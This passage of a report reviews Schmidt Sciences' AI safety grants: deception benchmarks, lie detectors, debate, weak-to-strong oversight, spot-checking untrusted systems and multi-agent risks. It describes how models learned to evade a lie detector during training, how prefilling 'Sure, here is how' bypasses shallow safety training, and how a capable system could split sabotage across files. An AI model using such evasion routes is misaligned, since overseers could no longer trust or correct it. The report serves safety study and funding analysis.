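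But a model could get a high score simply by doing what it is told. To check, a researcher can change the private instruction and keep everything else the same. These invented results show what the researcher might find:

| Private instruction | Model A lies | Model B lies |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the car and hide the accident | 80% | 34% |
| Sell the car | 4% | 12% |
| Sell the car and answer truthfully | 1% | 9% |

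Model A rarely lies unless someone tells it to. Model B lies three times as often as A when the instruction doesn't mention the accident, and it goes on lying in 9 percent of cases after an explicit instruction to be truthful. Let *d* be the probability that a model lies of its own accord and *f* the probability that it obeys an instruction to lie that it would otherwise have ignored. The benchmark's score is then

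*L* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*f*, so *f* = (*L* − *d*)/(1 − *d*).

For model A, *f* is about 79 percent, and for model B it is 25 percent. The benchmark mostly measures *f*, and the two models rank in the opposite order on *d*. With 200 conversations, the difference between 4 and 12 percent is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

There's still some doubt about what *f* means, because Model B might follow instructions well in general but object to this one. The researcher could compare the scores of about 20 models on this benchmark with their scores on an unrelated test of obedience, such as whether they answer in exactly four sentences when asked to. If the benchmark's correlation with that test were 0.9, but only 0.2 with other tests of deception, that would be strong evidence that it measures obedience more than deception.

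Noise can also produce a low correlation between two tests of the same property. If the tests have reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, where reliability is the share of the variation in a test's scores that isn't noise, their expected correlation is at most √(*r*₁*r*₂). For two deception tests with reliabilities of 0.6, that maximum is 0.6. A correlation of 0.2 would still be suspicious, but less so than if the tests had no noise.

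The researcher also has to check what the model internally represented as true. In a related call, Schmidt Sciences defined deceptive behavior as a contradiction between a model's statements or actions and its internal representation of what is true or what the best action is. An approximate test is to give the model the same documents in a separate conversation, where it has no reason to lie, and ask whether the car has been in an accident. If it answers no there too, it probably misread the documents, in which case the benchmark has counted a mistake as a lie.

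The original benchmark is still useful for some purposes. A regulator who worries that businesses will use AI to lie to their customers should look at the first row of the table, where model A is worse. A developer who worries that a model will hide things from its own developers should look at the second and third rows. The same scores can be valid evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another, so a benchmark's creators have to say which conclusion the scores are meant to support.

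### How valid existing benchmarks are

Published benchmarks often lack this sort of argument. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues, with a team of 29 expert reviewers, examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests to compare models, and only about half gave any evidence of construct validity. These figures don't measure how many benchmark scores are misleading, because a benchmark can be valid even if its creators never showed that it was.

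Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues, among them the program's grantee Daniel Kang, found some that clearly were. They tested an agent that does nothing on the airline tasks in τ-bench, the source of the customer service cases in Rabanser and colleagues' reliability study. It passed 38 percent of them. Some of the tasks are impossible by design, and the correct response is to leave the airline's records unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. On these tasks, the benchmark can't distinguish an agent that understood the airline's policy from one that did nothing. Zhu and colleagues turned problems like this into a checklist for people who build agent benchmarks. Applying it to a cybersecurity benchmark reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percent.

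A researcher can run a do-nothing agent on a test in an afternoon, and the check will be just as useful for agents that don't exist yet. But it detects only one obvious kind of flaw in a test. Gathering evidence that a test measures something as abstract as deceptiveness takes much more work, and the researcher may have to repeat some of it for each new generation of models.

### Whether a score predicts behavior

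A test can measure the right property and still poorly predict what happens after release. Predictive validity is evidence that a test score predicts behavior in real use. Schmidt Sciences is interested in such evidence from fields including healthcare, education and scientific research.

Suppose a lie detector is right 95 percent of the time on a test in which half the answers are lies. A company then installs it in a product where only one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 answers, 100 will be lies, and the detector will catch 95 of them. It will also flag 5 percent of the 99,900 honest answers, or 4,995. The test result was accurate, but fewer than 2 percent of the detector's warnings in the product will be about real lies, far below the 95 percent someone might have expected from the test.

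Rare failures are another difficulty. If a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, a test with 10,000 requests has about a 1 percent chance of triggering it. In a product that handles 10 million requests a day, it would happen about ten times daily. The agenda therefore includes research on how to estimate the probability of failures that may never appear in a test.

Researchers who want to establish predictive validity also have few models to work with. If they compared 15 models' test scores with the rate of incidents after release and found a correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly zero to 0.8, so the test might be nearly useless or very good. The true uncertainty would be larger, because models from the same company resemble each other. University researchers also lack the records of what the models did, which the companies hold.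 A professor could instead study a hospital or school system that is willing to share its data, but arranging this could take much of a three-year grant.

The staff want to know how much evidence is needed to rely on a test in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They also ask what result would prove such an argument wrong. An answer to the second question would be useful even if a team can't settle the first, because a company could then agree in advance to stop relying on a test that had failed.

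### When developers optimize for the test

A test may stop working because people start to use it. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model that are all equally safe and picks the one with the best score on a test whose standard error is 2 points. The winner will beat the average by about 3.7 points through luck alone, even if nobody trained on the questions. The apparent gain would disappear on a second test with new questions.

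Training directly against a test is riskier. The 2024 agenda's work on automated judges showed that a model's scores can keep rising after its real quality has started to fall. In 2025 Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, studied the same problem with lie detectors. Their detector used a model's internal activity to flag suspected lies to simulated human raters, who could then mark them down. In some conditions the model learned to evade the detector and went on deceiving in more than 85 percent of cases. It learned to be honest when the detector missed few enough lies, or when training kept it close enough to its starting point.

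This result is more encouraging than the 85 percent figure alone, because it gives conditions under which a test still works when it is used as a target. It isn't yet a guarantee, because anyone relying on it has to know how many lies the detector misses in a new model, and nobody has labeled those lies.

Schmidt Sciences wants evaluations that are "strategy-proof", meaning they remain valid even when someone tries to optimize against them. This is partly a problem of incentives, because a developer knows more about its model than an outside evaluator does and may prefer a test that the model will pass. Economists have studied similar problems between employers and workers for decades, and Schmidt Sciences' staff hope researchers will borrow from that work.

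### Remedies that outlast the training conditions

The second aim also covers methods for making models safer, which the 2024 agenda left out. Schmidt Sciences is looking for methods that change what a model learns, not only its answers. Its staff think much current safety training is superficial. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A model trained to begin with "I can't help with that" will usually stop there. If an attacker can make the answer begin with "Sure, here is how", the model may continue as if it had no safety training.

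A deeper remedy might train the model to break off a harmful answer partway through, or change the internal features that lead to it. One method mentioned in the agenda is process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. This might teach a model to reason well or to write steps that please the supervisor, and the agenda's question is how to tell which has happened. The validity problem from the previous topics applies here too, because nobody can show that a remedy changed what a model has learned without a good test for it.

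### How a weaker supervisor can judge a stronger system

All of this depends on someone being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. For a growing number of tasks no one can, so amplified oversight is a large part of the agenda's third aim.

One method is to break a task into pieces small enough to check. For example, an AI system might write a program with 50 files, too many for one reviewer to understand at once. A weaker model can check each file against a short description of what it should do, and a person can check whether the 50 descriptions add up to the right program. If the weaker model catches 90 percent of the errors in each file, the review will find most accidental errors. The review is less effective against sabotage, because a capable system could split a harmful function across two files so that each looks harmless.

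Debate uses a second strong system to help the supervisor find the part of the work that needs checking. Suppose a model presents a calculation with 1,024 steps and an opponent says the result is wrong. The supervisor can't check every step but can ask both systems for the intermediate result after step 512. If they disagree there, the error is in the first half, and if they agree, it is in the second. Repeating this ten times leaves one step for the supervisor to check, so an honest debater can win even if the supervisor doesn't understand the rest of the calculation.

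Most real disputes don't have a clear midpoint. A debater defending a false conclusion can also build an argument so complicated that the opponent knows it must be wrong but can't find the faulty step. Whether debate favors the truth depends on how often that happens, which theory alone doesn't settle.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about short stories. Two copies of a strong language model read the story and argued for different answers. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only the debate, including quotations that software had checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without any help. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76 percent of the time with the debate and 48 percent without help, when guessing would give 50 percent. Judges were more accurate when the researchers made the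 debaters more persuasive, even though persuasiveness could also help a debater defend a wrong answer.

The judges in this experiment could understand the story but hadn't been given it. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, debate again worked better than letting the judge answer alone. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. Schmidt Sciences worries most about this gap in capability. The debaters had not been specially trained to debate, however, so the method may do better in future.

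Supervisors also provide training data, and the agenda raises the question of when a weak one can train a strong model. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a measure in 2023, the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and the student is the same model trained on the weak teacher's answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 78 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the student has recovered 18 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 60 percent of the gap. When the team trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, its performance on language tasks typically fell between that of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above its teacher's but well below GPT-4's ceiling.

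A student can outperform its teacher because it already knows a good deal about the task and the teacher's random errors have no pattern for it to learn. It does learn systematic errors, so if a human supervisor always prefers confident answers, the student will learn to give them. Adding supervisors with the same bias doesn't help much. Three judges who are each right 80 percent of the time reach about 90 percent by majority vote if their errors are independent, but stay at 80 percent if they always make the same mistakes. Language models trained on similar text may well share mistakes, and the agenda includes looking for designs that can cope with this.

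The debate experiments support Schmidt Sciences' view that researchers can now test such methods. But the researchers could score their judges only because they already knew the right answers, and amplified oversight is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. The agenda also says that methods for controlling a system after release must be able to "scale indefinitely" as the gap between supervisor and system grows. Experiments on today's models can at most show where a method breaks down, and a claim that it works for every future gap would still need a theory.

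### The terms of the call

The 2026 agenda came with much larger grants. In a call that ran from February to May 2026, Schmidt Sciences offered one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more, both for one to three years. The smallest grant in the upper tier would be twice the 2025 maximum, and a single $5 million grant would equal half the cost of the first round.

The staff made clear that they preferred large proposals. They were most interested in projects that could change "what the field believes is possible" and favored collaborations among several investigators and laboratories. In the upper tier, they gave priority to projects that would be a main focus of the lead investigator's work. This addresses a weakness of academic grants, since a professor may hold several at once and leave most of the work to students. For the third aim, the staff were considering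 grouping projects to speed up experiments on oversight. Grantees can also ask for computing power, credits for commercial models and help from professional software engineers.

Schmidt Sciences gives two reasons for this approach on its program page. Large projects need time, computing power and expertise from several disciplines, and companies have weak incentives to pay for safety research whose benefits are widely shared or far off. The second reason supports a long research horizon, although a three-year maximum is ordinary for an academic grant.

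The call also lists common reasons for rejection. Some proposals lack a central focus. Others offer a benchmark, tool or evaluation without a credible argument for its validity, or promise to "explore" a subject without naming experiments and baselines. Still others don't explain what would follow if the project succeeded and what people would learn if it failed.

The warning about benchmarks is the clearest change from the first round, in which eight of the 27 projects were test environments or benchmarks. Teams could still propose one in 2026, but they would have to plan the kind of checks that the used-car example needed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues made a partial check of this kind when they compared their automated judge with human reviewers. The judge missed about half of the unsafe runs, which shows why grant reviewers might insist on such checks.

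The decisions promised for summer 2026 don't seem to be public yet. The program page lists only projects from the two earlier rounds, and the news on Schmidt Sciences' home page includes no new grants for trustworthy AI, so the number of awards, their total value and their subjects are unknown. The staff may have already chosen projects, since universities and funders often settle contracts before announcing grants.

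### The interpretability pilot

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The main call excluded projects devoted only to interpretability because Schmidt Sciences had opened a separate pilot program for them. The pilot offered grants of $300,000 to $1 million for one to three years, with proposals due on 26 May 2026. The length of a grant doesn't depend on its budget, so a team could ask for $1 million for a single year. Decisions on the pilot grants were also due in summer, and they don't appear in the same public lists.

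The pilot covers only how to detect deceptive behavior in language models, how to steer models away from it, and how to use the resulting tools in practice. Its broad definition of deception includes flattery at the expense of truth, selective omission and false claims about the model's own abilities. The best current detection method is a probe like Abdelnabi and Salem's, trained on labeled examples of honest and deceptive answers. No universal detector exists yet, and steering doesn't make models reliably truthful.

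Applicants had to aim for tools that beat methods with no access to the model's internals. This requirement is demanding and sensible, since a probe that detects 85 percent of lies adds little if another language model catches 88 percent by reading the conversation. The staff also welcomed some negative results, such as evidence that ordinary retraining consistently works better than steering based on interpretability. The pilot may lead to a much larger investment if it makes meaningful progress.

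A related competition addresses the problem of labels. In *Red Team*, Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs invited teams to create datasets of "on-policy" lies, which a model produces itself, rather than false statements that researchers write for it. (NDIF is an academic project that gives researchers access to the internals of large open models.) Each chosen team receives $10,000 and up to $2,000 of computing, and may get another $15,000 for delivering the dataset. Other teams then try to detect the lies without knowing what kinds of deception they will meet. Schmidt Sciences says this blinded design will force them to show that their tools work in practice. The competition directly tests whether a detector generalizes, and it costs a small fraction of what a research grant does.

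### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The table compares the first agenda with the 2026 agenda and call.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Nine, all about testing | 38 topics on misalignment, testing, remedies, oversight and interacting agents |
| Policy and governance | Excluded | Excluded |
| Red-teaming | Excluded | Excluded if it has no link to a science of robustness |
| New methods for making models safer | Excluded | Invited, apart from safeguards such as filters |
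| Catastrophic risks | Excluded | Some direct tests excluded |
| Conventional formal verification | Excluded | Not on the list of exclusions |
| Interpretability on its own | Not on the list of exclusions | Excluded, with a separate pilot |
| Grant size | No published cap, average about $370,000 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and more |
| Grant length | Not stated | One to three years |

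Schmidt Sciences kept only the exclusion of policy and governance unchanged. It dropped the exclusion of formal verification and reversed most of the one on safety methods. The exclusion of red-teaming now covers only the discovery of jailbreaks (requests that get around a model's safeguards) and other improvised attacks without a scientific purpose.

On catastrophic risk, the 2026 agenda now excludes direct tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, or for a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources, "which require security clearance or direct access to dangerous materials". Tests of self-copying normally require neither, so it isn't clear whether the staff meant to exclude all of them. Cyberattacks, which the 2024 agenda named, are no longer on the list, so Kang's work on them would now fit the rules if it had a clear link to safety.

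The 2026 agenda newly excludes general capability tests with no link to safety, research on fairness and bias outside the agenda's questions, methods such as watermarks for identifying AI-generated content, and near-term product engineering. The applied half of the 2024 agenda had invited benchmarks for problems that kept language models out of particular industries, so the last exclusion moves the program away from immediate use.

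The exclusion of safeguards, including filters on a model's inputs and outputs, may be the hardest to apply. Bengio's guardrail from the first round, which would check an agent's proposed actions and block the dangerous ones, sounds like a safeguard. But it also fits the third aim, which covers methods that let a weaker supervisor "verify, bound, or constrain" a stronger system after release. An applicant with a similar idea in 2026 would have done well to present it as research on oversight.

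## Grants made jointly with governments and AI companies

Schmidt Sciences also pays for research on oversight and on more abstract mathematics through the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The fund supports work on making AI systems do what people intend. Schmidt Sciences joined at its launch in July 2025, together with ARIA, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and other public and private backers.

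### The Alignment Project

The fund started with about £15 million, a large sum for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's main funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined, and the total had reached £27 million.

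According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then judged the full proposals, and 60 won grants, a success rate below 8 percent. The winners come from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000.

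Schmidt Sciences' share of the money doesn't appear to be public. OpenAI's contribution is £5.6 million, but the announcements by Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI give no figure for Schmidt Sciences and don't link its money to particular projects.

UK AISI deliberately chose research areas that it thinks the safety community underrates, many of them theoretical. Ben Van Roy of Stanford is working on a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how the rules around an AI system, and what it remembers or forgets, could shape its behavior. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the fund, argues that provable guarantees are the right approach when a solution must withstand optimization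 pressure, as a safety test must when developers train against it.

### Spot checks on an untrusted system

Debate, an oversight method in the 2026 agenda, needs two AI systems of similar ability, one of which must be honest. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) examines when a weak supervisor can manage with a single system that may be lying. The paper acknowledges support from the Alignment Project.

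Suppose an AI system reviews 10,000 customer service replies and reports that most of them are polite. Politeness is a matter of human judgment, and nobody has time to read all the replies. Complexity theorists would treat the human judge as an oracle, a source of answers that a program can consult but not look inside. The simplest of the paper's methods to follow has four steps:

1. The system works out all 10,000 answers and records each one with its question.
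2. It sends the supervisor a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list. After that, it can't change an entry without the supervisor noticing.
3. It proves, with a technique that Joe Kilian published in 1992, that a list with this fingerprint leads to the reported result. The supervisor can check the proof without reading the list.
4. The supervisor picks some entries at random, asks a person the same questions, and rejects the report if any answer differs.

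The method relies on the result being robust, meaning that it stays the same even if a small share ε of the answers is wrong. The supervisor checks 2/ε entries. If ε is 1 percent, that means 200 checks. When more than 1 percent of the answers are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most

(1 − 0.01)²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 percent,

and 600 checks reduce it to about 0.2 percent. When no more than 1 percent are false, the result is correct anyway. The same number of checks would be enough for a million replies.

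Other researchers had already proved that no such method works for every computation, because some results depend on every answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of a legal contract, taken from earlier research on debate. If every passage has to be correct, one bad passage changes the verdict, so the result isn't robust. They suggest that redundancy could help, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority. But if five people judge each of 10,000 passages, three false answers out of 50,000 are enough to hide a bad passage, so the result is robust to only two. That makes ε 0.00004, and the supervisor would need 50,000 checks, as many as there are answers. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into a theory of robustness.

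Assuming instead that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of limited degree reduces the work to a single check. A false polynomial can agree with the true one at only a few points, so checking a random point will almost certainly expose it. Databases can be converted into this form, but there is no known way to convert human judgment.

These results should be very durable. The four-step method assumes only that the system can't break the cryptography, and other versions in the paper don't need that assumption. It is much harder to estimate how long it will take to put the methods to use. Chen and colleagues have not tested them on AI systems and don't know which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough. The supervisor also needs a description of the procedure the system was supposed to follow, which rules out tasks people don't know how to do.

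### Training with a predictable outcome

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are using ideas from physics to make training more predictable. During training, a program called an optimizer adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its error, or loss. An ordinary optimizer behaves roughly like a ball rolling downhill with friction until it stops in a valley. Many valleys may be equally low, and it is hard to predict where the ball will stop. This is the problem of underspecified objectives from the 2026 agenda.

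Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimizer that removes the friction. The ball keeps its energy and goes on moving, and the time it spends in each region follows a known probability distribution. Textbook mechanics gives the basic idea. Let *E* be the ball's total energy, *V* the height of the landscape and *d* its number of dimensions. If the motion is chaotic enough to reach every accessible place, the time the ball spends near a point is proportional to

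(*E* − *V*)^(*d*/2 − 1).

With *E* = 1 and *d* = 10, the ball spends 16 times as long near a point at height 0.2 as near one at height 0.6. De Luca and Silverstein use different laws of motion, under which the ball slows down near the lowest loss, so their formula differs.

The formula could help a developer steer training. Suppose an aligned and a misaligned solution both have a loss of 0.2, but the misaligned one occupies a region nine times as large, so the ball will spend nine times as long there. Under the textbook formula, raising the loss in that region to about 0.54 would make the two equally likely, and the developer could calculate that value before training.

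To do so, the developer would have to recognize the misaligned region, which requires the valid tests that much of Schmidt Sciences' program is meant to develop. A real model also has billions of dimensions, and no training run lasts long enough to explore them all. UK AISI says the project will test the optimizer at meaningful scale and examine whether predictability gives developers practical control. If it does, developers could use the optimizer fairly soon, since replacing an optimizer doesn't require a new kind of model.

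### What Schmidt Sciences gains from a shared fund

The Alignment Project's grants don't seem unusually long. One supports five researchers for two years, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen, and that length is within the range of Schmidt Sciences' own grants. The grants differ more in how soon their results can be used. A company can apply Rabanser and colleagues' reliability measures to an agent today, but Chen and colleagues' method still needs a suitable task and a first experiment. Van Roy's project probably wouldn't have fit the 2025 call on reasoning models, which excluded broad alignment theory unrelated to inference-time compute.

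Joining the fund lets Schmidt Sciences support such theory without running a theory program or finding reviewers for every branch of mathematics, but it has less control over later rounds. In February 2026, UK AISI planned to open a second round that summer. By August, it said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Theorists whose work may take ten years to become useful can't count on this fund to pay for all of it.

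### Agents that are safe alone and fail together

The other joint effort is much closer to practice. On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org (Google's philanthropic arm) offered up to $10 million for research on large numbers of interacting AI agents. The call covers agents that belong to different people or companies, so no one controls them all.

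A small market shows why testing each agent separately isn't enough. Ten people each own an agent that holds some shares and sells them if the price drops below a limit. The limits are $99, $98 and so on down to $90, and each sale lowers the price by $1. Each agent is cautious and, on its own, harmless. But if an outside trade lowers the price from $100 to $98.50, the first agent sells, which lowers the price to $97.50, so the second agent sells too. After all ten have sold, the price is $88.50, and the original $1.50 drop has grown to $11.50.

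If each sale had lowered the price by only 50 cents, the first would have brought it to $98 and the selling would have stopped, because the second agent sells only below $98. A small change in the market makes the difference between one sale and ten, and none of the owners could have discovered this by testing their own agent.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out four areas of research:

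- **Testbeds:** how to build realistic environments for many agents, and how to tell when results from a simulation will hold outside it.
- **Agent networks:** how the behavior of a group depends on its size, its members and the connections between them, including sudden changes like the one in the market example.
- **Infrastructure:** how to make systems for identity, reputation and binding commitments work when someone can copy, change or delete an agent.
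- **Oversight and control:** how to detect collusion, trace a failure to the agents that caused it, and intervene, for example with a circuit breaker that pauses trading.

A proposal to study the ten-agent market by itself would have been out of scope. The funders excluded toy systems, including simple games and auctions, unless applicants had a credible way to extend the results to realistic populations of agents that use language, tools and memory. They also excluded purely conceptual or philosophical work with no technical element or plausible path to implementation. Applicants could still propose some theoretical work, such as a formal definition of when a group of agents has a goal of its own, but the definition had to be practical to apply. According to the call, some existing definitions require an infeasible number of observations.

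The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes grants for projects lasting one or two years, with up to $300,000 for exploratory work and up to $1 million for more ambitious projects. Schmidt Sciences manages the call and usually pays for its own multi-year projects one year at a time, with later payments depending on progress. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expect to announce decisions in autumn 2026. No awards seem to be public yet.

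The call uses near-term methods to study a situation that is still mostly in the future, since most groups of agents today have a single owner. The funders have good reason not to wait, because companies are already adopting standard protocols for communication between agents, and widely used protocols are hard to replace. A finding about the protocols' security could be much less useful once everyone has settled on a flawed design.

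### Independence from AI companies

AI companies are involved in much of this research. Schmidt Sciences offered credits for OpenAI's models in its 2025 call, OpenAI helps fund the Alignment Project, and Google DeepMind helps fund the multi-agent call. Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, received one of the program's first grants and advises the Alignment Project.

The worry is that companies will influence what outsiders learn about their products, even without suppressing any results. A company could favor questions whose answers are unlikely to hurt it, and researchers who depend on its models might hesitate to publish something that could lead the company to revoke their access.

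The funders clearly shaped the questions in the multi-agent call. The three papers they cite as inspiration came from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, all of which are funding the call. The funders consider applications jointly, and whichever one pays for a project may attach its own conditions.

OpenAI had less opportunity to influence the Alignment Project's first round. UK AISI had published its research agenda months before OpenAI contributed, and ELLIS Institute Tübingen announced its award nine days before OpenAI announced its funding. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's statement that its funding did not influence the selection process and only allowed the fund to support additional vetted projects. The dates are consistent with that statement. Anthropic, however, was a backer from the start.

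Advisers can have conflicts of interest too. Kolter and Yoshua Bengio both advise a fund that OpenAI supports, and the fund gave a grant to Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, for Scientist AI. The advisers guide the fund's strategy, while the reviewers and moderation board assess proposals. This separation helps if advisers stay out of decisions about their own organizations. There's no public evidence that either man improperly influenced an award.

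The usual reply to these concerns is that academics can't study the most advanced models without help from the companies that own them. UK AISI says its computing and model credits make experiments possible "beyond typical academic reach". OpenAI makes the related argument that leading developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, but that outside teams are essential for testing ideas that don't fit a company's plans.

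This argument strongly supports giving researchers access to companies' models, especially in the multi-agent call, where applicants had to work with frontier-model agents. It gives less support to letting companies help choose the questions or the grantees, because a company could donate credits and leave those decisions to others. It also doesn't apply to much of the theory, such as the work by Chen and colleagues, which didn't require access to any company's model.

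The program's grantees have published results that companies may not have liked, including Rabanser and colleagues' on reliability and Vijayvargiya and colleagues' on the damage GPT-5 did in a simulated office. These papers are evidence against outright suppression, but companies could still influence which studies researchers propose. Schmidt Sciences could reduce the dependence on AI companies by buying model access at the normal price, although a company could still change or withdraw a model during a study.

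## Whether one- to three-year academic grants suit the pace of AI

Schmidt Sciences pays academics to do basic safety science mainly because it expects AI companies to spend too little on it. On its program page, Schmidt Sciences argues that companies have more to gain from better products, especially when the benefits of safety research are "diffuse or long-horizon". It therefore calls advances in this science a global public good that philanthropy should support. In economics, a public good is something, such as a published theorem, that anyone can use without paying and without leaving less for others.

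### The public-good argument

Diffuse benefits and slow ones put companies off for different reasons. Suppose a better way to check safety tests would cost $2 million to develop and would save each of six companies $1 million. Together they would gain $6 million, but a company that paid for the work alone would lose $1 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Now suppose a single company would get the whole benefit of a project, worth $10 million, but only after ten years. If it wants a return of 15 percent a year, it values that benefit today at

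$10 million / 1.15¹⁰ ≈ $2.5 million,

and would turn down a project that costs $3 million. A philanthropy that discounts the future at 3 percent would value the same benefit at about $7.4 million.

University researchers make a similar case for public money. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a workshop that Rajeev Alur organized for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's academic research. It argues that companies give safety less priority because it is hard to turn into revenue, so safety is a good subject for publicly funded academics. The report is about academic research in general, not Schmidt Sciences' program.

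The argument is stronger for some of the program's projects than for others. A company that sells an email assistant will lose customers if strangers can hijack it, so it has reason to pay for a defense like CaMeL. It has much less reason to pay for a general theory of benchmark design, or for a study that might show that its newest agent does more damage than the last one. In the joint call on interacting agents, Schmidt Sciences and its partners list as a selection criterion whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. The main 2026 call has no separate criterion of this kind.

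A nonprofit with full-time staff could do much of the same research, and the program accepts applications from nonprofits, so even a strong case for philanthropy isn't enough to justify giving the money to professors. The case for funding universities is that they employ statisticians, psychologists and economists whose skills the field has hardly used and who are unlikely to join an AI company. These researchers can contribute only if they have the necessary equipment.

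### What academics lack

AI researchers depend on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A typical academic in a 2024 survey could use about four at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Universities own more, but still very few by industry standards. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* notes that Princeton announced the purchase of 300 Nvidia H100s, then the best GPUs available, in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000.

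The gap is also growing. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) estimates that computing capacity grows by about 18 percent a year at US universities and 78 percent a year in industry. At those rates, university capacity would grow 1.6-fold during a three-year grant and industry capacity 5.6-fold.

Memory limits what a researcher can do with four H100 GPUs, which hold 320 gigabytes in total. A model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the researcher could run it, record its internal activity and train a lie detector on the recordings. Retraining all its parameters with a standard method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, which requires at least 14 GPUs. With four, the researcher could retrain a model with 7 billion parameters.

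Researchers need hardly any equipment to test a commercial model, because it runs on the company's computers. If a team runs an agent five times on each of 1,000 tasks, each run uses 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), and the company charges $10 per million tokens, the study costs $5,000. Studying how safety changes with a model's size costs far more if the team has to train a series of models.

Schmidt Sciences arranged computing for its first grantees through the Center for AI Safety. In 2026 it let applicants choose between money for computing and time on its own GPUs, and offered help from software engineers through its Virtual Institute for Scientific Software. The engineers may matter as much as the GPUs, since an environment like Vijayvargiya and colleagues' simulated office needs constant upkeep and students get little academic credit for it. A team that spent $300,000 of a $1 million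 grant on GPUs at $3 an hour could keep only about four running for three years, though that would be twice what the typical academic in the survey had.

The support Schmidt Sciences lists doesn't give professors a leading commercial model's parameters, its training data or records of how customers use it. Credits for querying a model don't help answer questions about its internals, and a larger grant wouldn't get professors any of this material because the company won't sell it.

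Some evidence suggests that computing power matters less than these comparisons imply. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 of their first authors. Papers that used more computing got more citations, but the amount used was not strongly related to whether the authors worked in universities or companies. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language-technology conferences. Both studies measure attention from other researchers, which is a poor guide to whether a developer can use a result. Researchers also tend to choose questions they have the computing power to answer, so published papers can't show which experiments nobody attempted.

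Universities are short of people too. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists both skilled staff and computing among the causes of unequal AI research, and says wider access to computing is unlikely to reduce the inequality much. The program's support therefore looks adequate for testing existing models and studying small open ones, but inadequate for experiments on how companies train their best models.

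### How far AI could move during a grant

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. A simple version gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time, and β is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 12 hours and β = 1, the model would succeed 80 percent of the time on 3-hour tasks, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 7 minutes. In its 2026 agenda, Schmidt Sciences asks how the horizon changes with a model's size, its inference-time compute and the software around it.

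If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*D*) in *m* months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months. The table shows how much the horizon would grow at each rate.

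| Doubling time | 12 months | 18 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
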